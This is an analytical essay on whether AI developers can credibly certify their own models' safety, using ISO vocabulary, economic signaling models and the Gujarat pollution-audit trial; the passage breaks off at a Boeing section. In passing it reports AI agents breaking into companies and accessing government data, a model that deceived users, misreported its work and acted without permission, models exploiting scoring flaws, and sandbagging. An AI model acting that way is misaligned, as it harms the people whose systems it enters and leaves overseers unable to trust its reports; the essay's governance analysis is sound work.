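# Can AI developers certify their own safety and judge their rivals? The limits of self-assessment and the case for neutral bodies

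## What does certifying an AI system's safety involve, and who does it now?

Safety certification is a formal written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a set of requirements. People rely on these statements for lifts, medical devices and electrical goods because few buyers could check such products themselves. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), now make similar statements about their own products. For example, a developer may state that a model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, or that its safeguards hold up under attack. Unlike lifts, which an outside inspector normally checks, frontier models are assessed mostly by the companies that build and sell them.

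### The vocabulary

Testing, auditing and certifying an AI system are different jobs that different people can do, though people often use the words interchangeably. Even an ordinary product like a child's car seat involves all three, along with a few less familiar jobs.

| Job | What it is | With a child's car seat |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measuring a characteristic by a set procedure | A laboratory crashes the seat at a fixed speed and records the forces on a dummy |
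| Assessment | Judging whether the evidence as a whole supports a claim | An engineer weighs the crash results, the fitting instructions and past complaints before calling the seat safe for a two-year-old |
| Audit | Checking specific claims or practices against criteria set beforehand, using non-public evidence | An auditor goes through the factory's records to see whether staff kept to the production process |
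| Certification | An outside body's written statement that the product meets the requirements | A certification body issues the approval that the maker prints on the label |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent | A national accreditation body examines the crash laboratory |
| Standard-setting | Writing the requirements | A committee fixes the crash speed and how far the dummy's head may move |
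| Arbitration | Settling a dispute between parties who have agreed to accept an outsider's decision | Two makers quarrel over an advertisement that calls one seat safer, and an arbitrator decides |

Testing and assessment are easy to confuse in AI, where companies call their tests "evaluations". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as one particular test and an assessment as a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. A test's raw results can differ widely from the judgement reached after reviewing them. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the raw results suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers threw out the successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the task or the scoring, the estimate from the same test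 data fell to about 6 hours.

ISO/IEC 17000, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) and its electrical counterpart, defines the international vocabulary for most of these jobs. Its umbrella term is conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. ISO classifies assessments by who does them. In first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the product checks it, as when the car-seat maker runs its own crash laboratory. In second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the product checks it, such as a shop chain that tests seats before stocking them. This category also includes consumer groups and regulators who enforce consumer-protection law. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

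ISO counts an assessment as first-party even when an outside consultant does it, if the consultant acts on the maker's behalf and under the maker's control. This is probably the most useful line in the standard for AI, because developers often bring in outside testers, and whether that work is first-party or third-party depends on who controls it.

In ISO's terms, a provider's own statement that it meets the requirements is a declaration, and only a third party's statement is a certification. PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026) lists a separate pair of standards for the "supplier's declaration of conformity", so a company vouching for itself is a recognized practice. But "self-certification", the usual word for a developer's announcement that it meets a safety standard, is strictly a contradiction, and it gives the announcement some of the authority of an outside check that nobody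 has made.

ISO distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. An outsider can verify that an AI model scored below a danger threshold on a past test. The claim that the model will be safe after public release is about the future, and supporting it takes judgement as well as measurement.

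### How a frontier model reaches release

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, and the weeks before the release show the usual sequence fairly clearly.

Certifying an AI system's safety starts with a safety framework, a document in which the developer names the dangerous capabilities it will look for, the levels at which it will require stronger protection, and the people who decide. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. The company commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a Critical model. Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it calls voluntary and has issued in five versions since September 2023. A template that METR (2025) offers to developers includes a heading for "risk acceptance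 determination", the decision about how much risk is tolerable. At this step, the developer sets its own standard and can change it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising its framework in August, just as Astra approached the Critical level for cyberattack capability.

The next step is testing. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are frontier developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes a two-stage process that internal teams carry out. They first check whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, they apply safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Kumari found in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that much of this work still happens inside the companies.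 It combines automated question sets with red-teaming, in which specialists try to trick the model past its safeguards. Developers examine their own models first and choose which outsiders to invite. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and METR as bodies that have tested its models.

Someone then has to decide what the results mean. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends the safeguards. Company leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee, according to the commentator Alex Goryachev. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the threshold.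 Two days later it released the model with stronger protections.

OpenAI made two judgements about itself there. It found that Astra was Critical, which went against its short-term interest because the label brought extra safeguards and scrutiny, so self-judgement is not always lenient. It also found the safeguards sufficient to ship, which was in its short-term interest, and OpenAI itself interprets what counts as sufficient.

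Anthropic's arrangement in the February 2026 version of its policy is fairly similar. The company writes risk reports that set out the danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report when the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, roughly the danger a model adds to what already exists. Review by an independent third party is compulsory only if the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar, according to GovAI) and Anthropic itself deems the report "significantly redacted".

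Last, the developer publishes a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, the tests, their results and the safeguards. It is the closest thing a frontier model has to a certificate, though in ISO's terms it is closer to a declaration. OpenAI published a safety summary for Astra on release day. The system card from OpenAI (2026) includes a log of later changes. On 22 September, the company noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and added Astra's results on the new versions. Keeping a log is good practice, but the developer still picks the tests, reports the scores and edits the record. Legislators have begun to take an interest in publication, and AI News cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, but a duty to publish does not by itself make anyone else responsible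 for judging the model's safety.

Safety checks now matter before release as well, because a model can do harm before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate protections for research, use by the company's own staff and use by the public. Outsiders have even less information about a model before its release than after it.

### What developers think outsiders are for

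The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessment three functions. One is confirmation, where an outsider checks the developer's work. The outsider may rerun the tests, review whether they measure the right thing (a quiz on pathogens may show only that a model knows microbiology), or follow the reasoning from results to conclusion. Each method has limits. Reruns are expensive and need a near-identical copy of the model. A review of test design will not catch a bug in how the developer ran the test. Someone who reads only the argument sees how the safeguards were designed to work, but they may perform differently under stress.

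The Forum uses "robustness" for work in which outsiders apply their own methods or attack the safeguards as a criminal might. This can find problems that the developer never thought to look for, which confirmation cannot do. The remaining function, supplementation, means giving the developer expertise or extra help, for example in biology or in classified fields. The Forum concedes that this is less about evaluating safety claims, and although it may make a model safer, it doesn't give the public an independent assessment.

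The Forum says third-party assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal processes. It reasonably argues that internal teams know their systems better than outsiders can, and that there are few qualified outside organisations and no agreed technical standards for the tests. No serious proposal would end developers' own testing, but the Forum's position leaves open the harder question of whose view prevails when internal and external assessors disagree. The Forum also describes developers as engaging outsiders at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves developers to decide when they need checking.

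In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, a set of proposals aimed mainly at the US federal government, Anthropic (2026) writes that "self-assessment is not enough" but acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. The proposals cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Each would publish a safety framework, system cards and a risk report at least every six months. Once a year, each would certify to a government agency that it had followed its own framework, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation.

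The company would also have to hire at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company within six months of the law passing. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, question the developer, and publish a review that states any disagreement with the report's key claims. Anthropic acknowledges that its scheme is vulnerable to "evaluator shopping", where companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

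This is a real but partial concession. Self-certification remains central, the developer still hires the evaluator unless an agency intervenes, and none of it is binding until a legislature acts. In its February policy, the company promised outside review in far fewer cases than the June proposals would require of the whole industry.

In its playbook on evaluation methods, published on 29 May 2026, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports: that a model can do something when pushed hard, that a safeguard withstands attack, or that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. It also asks them to report the model's tools and budget, because these affect the results. In one UK AI Security Institute exercise, a tenfold increase in the text a model could process and produce improved its performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still improving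 at the highest limit tested. OpenAI also asks evaluators to check for distortions such as leaked answers, broken tasks and "sandbagging", where a model underperforms on purpose.

All of this would make both outside and inside reports easier to trust. But the playbook does not cover who should appoint or pay the evaluator, and OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its makers' intentions. The company came closer to admitting the conflict of interest in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), where it described outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation". In November 2026 it named four organisations as embedded evaluators, outsiders whom a developer gives access to some of its internal models and records. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be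 enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised, and one said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

### Certifying oneself, judging a rival, setting common rules

Developers certify their own systems at nearly every step of the release process. Their assurances are limited evidence of safety because they have a stake in the result, and the obvious remedy is an outside assessor.

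One company may declare a competitor's model unsafe or its testing careless, but such judgments have no formal place in the certification process. A rival fits ISO's definition of a third party because it is independent of the provider and need not be a user of the product. But it lacks impartiality, which ISO defines separately as objectivity about the outcome and explains as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. The developer gains from a good finding, and a competitor may gain from a bad one. A neutral body must be free of both interests and of control by either company.

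Setting common rules means deciding what every developer's tests must show. Anthropic now separates the plans it will carry out alone from its recommendations for the industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the company's work with government testers as a foundation for practices that others could standardise. Both companies have knowledge that any rule-writer would need. But the rules would bind each company and its competitors, so each has a reason to prefer requirements that its own models already meet. In the older system, the rule-writer at least doesn't judge who meets the rules. ISO writes standards for much of the world's industry and issues no certificates.

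## Why does a developer's own assurance carry limited weight?

A developer that calls its own model safe may well be right, but it would probably say the same if it were wrong, so outsiders learn little from its assurance. This argument assumes that the developer gains from a favourable finding, that outsiders cannot check the evidence, and that the developer of an unsafe model could make the same claim.

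A developer gains financially from finding its own model safe, because it can then sell the model, keep its customers and satisfy its investors. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) notes that users promised to switch to Anthropic when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Investors put $81 billion into Anthropic when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. An accident would also hurt the developer, but it may never happen or may mostly harm other people, whereas the sales come immediately.

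In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, whether the conclusions hold more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They accept that many of the missing details are legitimately confidential and that outsiders would need expertise to interpret them.

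OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. That may be true, but a company with a worse model could have made the same claim just as easily.

The argument needs all three premises. If developers lost money by calling a model safe, people would have good reason to believe them, just as they have good reason to believe OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical, which was unwelcome to the company. If outsiders could check the evidence, they wouldn't need the assurance. If only safe developers could give the assurance, it would prove that a developer was safe.

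### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that how much an informed speaker can convey this way to a listener who has to act on it depends on how far their interests diverge.

In their best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose the number measures how safe a model is. The listener wants to act on the true number, and the speaker wants the listener to act on a slightly higher one. The speaker can't credibly report the exact number, because the speaker would inflate each report and the listener would learn to discount it.

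A speaker who wants the listener to be too optimistic by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, can still report credibly, but with at most two grades: "low" for values below 0.3 and "high" for values above it. A listener who hears "low" acts on 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "high" acts on 0.65. A speaker whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants the listener to act on 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either grade. Once the speaker wants to inflate the number by 0.25 or more, even two grades are not credible, and the listener does best to ignore the speaker.

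If a developer always wanted outsiders to think its model perfectly safe, whatever the truth, they could learn nothing from its assurances. Real developers' incentives are probably less extreme, because a disaster would harm them too. Their statements therefore carry some information, though less than the wording suggests.

### The credibility ceiling

A short calculation shows how much an outsider should believe. Let p be the chance, in the outsider's view, that a system is safe before the developer says anything. Let q be the chance that the developer would declare an unsafe system safe. Assume, generously, that the developer always declares a safe system safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the outsider's confidence after the declaration:

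confidence = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If 700 of 1,000 models are safe (p = 0.7), and a developer passes all the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones (q = 0.8), it will declare 940 models safe and be wrong about 240 of them. Hearing that the developer has declared a model safe should therefore raise someone's confidence that it is safe from 70% to about 74%. These values are illustrative, and q is hard for outsiders to measure because they seldom learn which of the approved models were unsafe.

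With those values, the credibility ceiling is 74%. The developer cannot raise it by repeating the claim or writing a longer report, as long as an unsafe developer could do the same. The calculation also favors the developer by assuming that it declares every safe model safe. If it mistakenly held back a tenth of its safe models, it would make 630 correct declarations and the same 240 wrong ones, and confidence would fall to 72%.

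Suppose an outside checker reviews the 940 approved models and never rejects a safe one. If it catches 80% of the 240 unsafe models, 48 remain, and confidence in a model that passes both stages rises to about 94%. If it catches 20%, 192 remain, and confidence is about 78%. The table repeats the calculation for people who start out more doubtful or more trusting, with q still at 0.8.

| Confidence beforehand | After the developer's declaration | After a check that catches 20% | After a check that catches 80% |
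|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

A developer's assurance that its own system is safe changes nobody's mind much. A strong check makes the most difference to sceptics and very little to people who already trusted the developer. This may be partly why people inside a company, who already trust its work, can see outside checks as a poor use of their time.

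The catch rate in these sums is the share of the *developer's misses* that the checker finds, which can be very different from the checker's general skill. Suppose a checker can recognise 60 of the 300 unsafe models. If the developer had already held back those same 60, the checker removes none of the 240 that the developer missed, and confidence stays at 74%. This is a danger when a checker reruns the developer's tests with the same settings, because it will repeat any error in them and its agreement will look like confirmation. A less skilled checker with different methods may catch more of the developer's misses.

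### Honest mistakes count too

It is tempting to read q as a measure of dishonesty, but it covers every reason that a developer might pass an unsafe system.

One reason is that developers can make honest mistakes when testing their own models. In September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. It recorded the correction openly, but until then anyone using the figures was relying on incorrect results. Some errors would be harder to find. According to Transformer, OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that it would probably fail to notice if the model deliberately underperformed.

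Another reason is motivated reasoning, where people accept an answer too easily because it is the one they wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later wrote that, based on retrospective testing, it believed the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. This may be correct, but OpenAI was testing its own safeguards and had a strong reason to prefer that result, which could make the findings too favourable even if everyone involved was honest.

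We can roughly estimate how much a developer's sincerity matters. Suppose its tests miss 180 of the 300 unsafe models and flag the other 120, and managers explain away half of those warnings. This produces the 240 wrong declarations. A perfectly sincere company would act on every warning but still pass the 180 models its tests missed. Its ceiling would be about 80%, compared with 74% for the less scrupulous company.

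People have argued for years over whether AI companies mean what they say about danger. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged instead that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei "aren't faking it". In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's proposal for a way to slow AI development was a genuine call to slow down. On these numbers, an outsider who became certain of a company's sincerity would gain only six percentage points of confidence, and would still doubt whether the company's tests work.

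### Reputation, disclosure and liability

A developer could try to make its assurance more credible without allowing outside inspection, by giving people another reason to think it wouldn't approve an unsafe model. The most familiar reason is reputation. A company that expects to be in business for years has a lot to lose if customers catch it making false claims.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible and could lead to real improvements across the industry. But it rewards practices that recruits can see from outside, and they usually can't see from outside whether a model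 is safe.

Reputation also depends on failures becoming public. KTVU reported that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies in May. Jackson criticised OpenAI for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

Even a clean safety record is weak evidence when disasters are rare. If an unsafe model had a 5% chance of causing a visible disaster each year, a first year without one would raise an outsider's confidence that the model is safe only from 70% to 71%. The next model is also a different product and may be less safe. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's own safety tests.

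Publishing evidence would be more persuasive if outsiders could verify it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who can keep quiet about quality but can't lie about it. If products are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in quality and every seller keeps quiet, buyers assume the average, 50, so every seller above 50 gains by disclosing. Buyers then assume that a silent seller's product is worth about 25, so sellers above 25 disclose as well. This continues until only the worst seller has no reason to disclose, and buyers can take silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

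If this held for AI, outsiders could learn a lot from what a system card leaves out. But it holds only if buyers know that the seller has the information, disclosure has few drawbacks, and buyers can verify what is disclosed. Outsiders may not know which tests a developer ran. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could help criminals, so even a careful developer has reasons to withhold them, and outsiders can infer little from the omission.

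Verification is probably the hardest condition to meet. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, and they propose four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, but at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. The lowest level matches the best of current practice, and the top two aren't yet feasible even for auditors with deep access. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

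A developer could still make its assurance more credible by naming its tests in advance and promising to publish every result, so that readers would notice if one were missing. But someone else would have to confirm that the published figures were real, so the added credibility would not come from the developer alone.

Legal liability works on the same principle as warranties, which Grossman also examined. A company that sells sound goods can cheaply promise to pay for failures because it expects few of them, while the same promise would ruin a company that sells bad goods. A developer that accepted responsibility for harm, by contract or by law, would be making a similar promise.

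The promise is weaker when the harm is very large and the culprit is hard to identify. Suppose a developer would earn $10 billion by releasing an unsafe model and had a 5% chance of being held responsible in court for a disaster. The damages would have to exceed $200 billion for the expected penalty to outweigh the earnings, and many companies could not pay that much. Blame can also be hard to establish. KTVU quotes the research lab Transluce on AI agents that tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents in earlier incidents, but Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

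Liability gives a developer a reason to look harder for faults, which may reduce honest errors. But a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will accept liability willingly, because it doesn't expect to pay.

### When an expensive act is convincing

If a developer's assurances are too easy to give to be convincing, it might do something expensive instead. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when this works. In its model, employers cannot tell able workers from less able ones, but they can see how much education each has. An able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able worker is worth 1. A unit of education costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1, because the less able worker finds studying harder.

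Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. An able worker gets the education, because it costs 0.75 and raises the wage by 1. A less able worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, and so goes without. Employers can then tell the two apart, even if the education taught nothing useful. If the education were cheap enough to be worthwhile for everyone, employers would learn nothing from it.

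A delay to an AI model can work the same way. Suppose a delay costs any developer 3 in lost business and earns it 2 in good publicity. A careful developer also values the extra safety work at 2, so it gains 1 by waiting. A careless developer doesn't value the work and would lose 1 by waiting, so it releases on schedule. Here, a delay is good evidence of care. But if the delay cost only 1, both developers would gain by waiting, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart. To judge a delay, outsiders need some idea of what it cost and whether a careless developer would also have waited.

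When a developer pauses its work, it may mean that the company has high standards or that it has a serious problem. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its model work in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. An outsider could conclude that OpenAI was more cautious than Anthropic or that it had more reason for caution.

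### OpenAI's shelved model

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in an interview reported in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It would also continue with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks unaided, but OpenAI said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

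This was a real sacrifice, because OpenAI had used earlier conferences to launch products for software developers, customers for whom it competes with Anthropic. Jackson expected some people to call the decision a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. He pointed out that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which makes a stunt less likely but doesn't rule it out.

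The sacrifice turned out to be fairly short. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement and between two and seven weeks later than an October launch would have been. By OpenAI's account, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the model for customers' "hardest projects", so it filled the same place at the top of the range. OpenAI had also said that it would build future versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1, so it did not discard the underlying work.

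Companies also have a commercial reason to hold back a model with these faults, because few customers want an assistant that misreports its work and ignores the limits they set. A company that cared little about public safety might have made the same decision, especially after a summer of headlines about its agents breaking into other organisations.

The episode may justify only a small increase in an outsider's confidence in OpenAI's next declaration. Suppose the outsider thinks OpenAI is equally likely to be a strict company, which passes half of its unsafe models, or a lax one, which passes 90%. With p at 0.7, a declaration from OpenAI deserves about 77% confidence. OpenAI then holds back an unsafe model, which a strict company is five times as likely to do as a lax one. The chance that OpenAI is strict rises to about 83%, and confidence in its next declaration rises to about 80%. If a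 lax company would have been as likely as a strict one to hold back this model, for commercial reasons, confidence stays at 77%.

The gain of three points also depends on outsiders knowing what happened, and most of what they know comes from OpenAI. Jain described the faults but gave no test scores and did not state the exact standard. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 missed it narrowly or badly, or how many released models only just met it. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected to the company making it itself. He wrote that outsiders were "forced to take its word" that it would fix the faults without further breaches.

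### Anthropic's delayed training run

In late November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, when it learns from a very large amount of data. The start moved from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

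Anthropic said it would use the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and set up computing systems that would make its models harder to steal. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. He also proposed legislation in the essay.

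In one respect this is better evidence of care than OpenAI's decision. The National reported that Amodei said the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". A company that slows down only after an accident may be limiting the damage to its reputation, but an unforced delay is harder to explain that way. The timing was also awkward for a newly listed company. Scripps News reported that Anthropic's valuation had reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and had since fallen to about $1.3 trillion, and that Amodei described the setbacks in launching models as "costly delays". Amodei also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

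However, outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying this run. A company's training schedule is normally private, so outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the run would otherwise have started in November. Training runs can also be delayed for ordinary reasons, such as late equipment, and a company in that position could describe the delay as caution without giving up anything more.

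Investors didn't obviously penalize Anthropic for the delay either. The National reported that the company's shares were trading more than 8% higher on the day of the announcement. AI shares had been volatile, so a single day's price doesn't show what investors thought of the delay, but it doesn't suggest that the delay was expensive.

The delay is also evidence about the company's priorities rather than about any model. OpenAI was responding to test results from a finished system, while Anthropic was postponing a system that did not yet exist. In the earlier example, the tests missed 180 unsafe models and managers explained away 60 warnings. A company with better priorities would stop explaining away the warnings, but it would miss fewer unsafe models only if the extra six weeks produced better tests. Outsiders would have to examine the tests to know whether they had improved.

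Before either of these decisions, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, commented on earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. A developer could partly meet this need by publishing, before training starts, which results would make it stop. Anthropic could also have its embedded evaluators confirm when the run was originally due to begin and what has to improve before it does.

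## What happened in other industries when firms judged themselves or paid their judges?

Outsiders can only guess how often AI developers pass unsafe models, but researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how often pollution auditors wrongly passed factories. They then changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured it again. Aviation, credit ratings and accounting have had similar, well-documented failures, but no experiment as well controlled as this one.

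### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to send the state regulator a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year and measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. But auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for filing a false report.

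Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the regulator, of all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The trial randomly assigned 240 plants to stay in the old system and 233 to enter a new one.

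In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant. In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

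False reports were common in the old system. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where re-checks found only 19%. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The first two rows of the table come from the trial, and the other two follow from them if we assume that auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was within it.

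| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Chance that a reading over the limit passes | 65% | 14% |
| Confidence that a reported pass is true | 66% | 92% |

The third row is q from the earlier calculation, here for an auditor instead of a developer. If an official knew only that 56% of readings were within the limit, a pass in the old system would raise the official's confidence in a reading to just 66%. The auditors were outsiders with licences and technical training, but officials could still learn fairly little from their reports while the plants chose and paid them.

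Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm reported a passing reading 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system than in the old one. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones, and a regulator that only tried to recruit more honest firms would probably have missed most of the problem.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced the difference to 0.11. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it was at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely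 rose.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a reading was less than 50% over the limit. Accurate reports gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up because these plants expected the regulator to act on the reports.

### Which change did the work?

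The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. For example, the 80% reduction is not evidence that an AI policy that copied only the central fund would work.

The evidence about the separate parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution in that system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else might have changed that season. Audit firms that had recently had a reading re-checked also reported more accurately at plants in the old system, perhaps because they expected re-checks there too.

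For the rest, Duflo and colleagues rely on economic reasoning. If a regulator only raised auditors' pay, auditors could take the money and keep inventing readings. If it only added re-checks, an auditor who needed to be rehired would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would remove that incentive, but auditors would still skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover their cost. This reasoning is persuasive, but the trial didn't test it.

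Two years is also a short time, and the engineering colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Gujarat was still convinced enough to adopt random assignment statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditor, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice, and the plant pays a fixed price. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random. But Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out that a government officer's findings override the auditor's when they conflict, and that nobody has to publish the audits. A regulator that wanted to protect a plant could therefore overrule an honest auditor without the public finding out.

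### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners, but it has long let manufacturers do much of the checking. Boeing employs people who examine and approve its designs on the FAA's behalf. They answer to the FAA for this work, but Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

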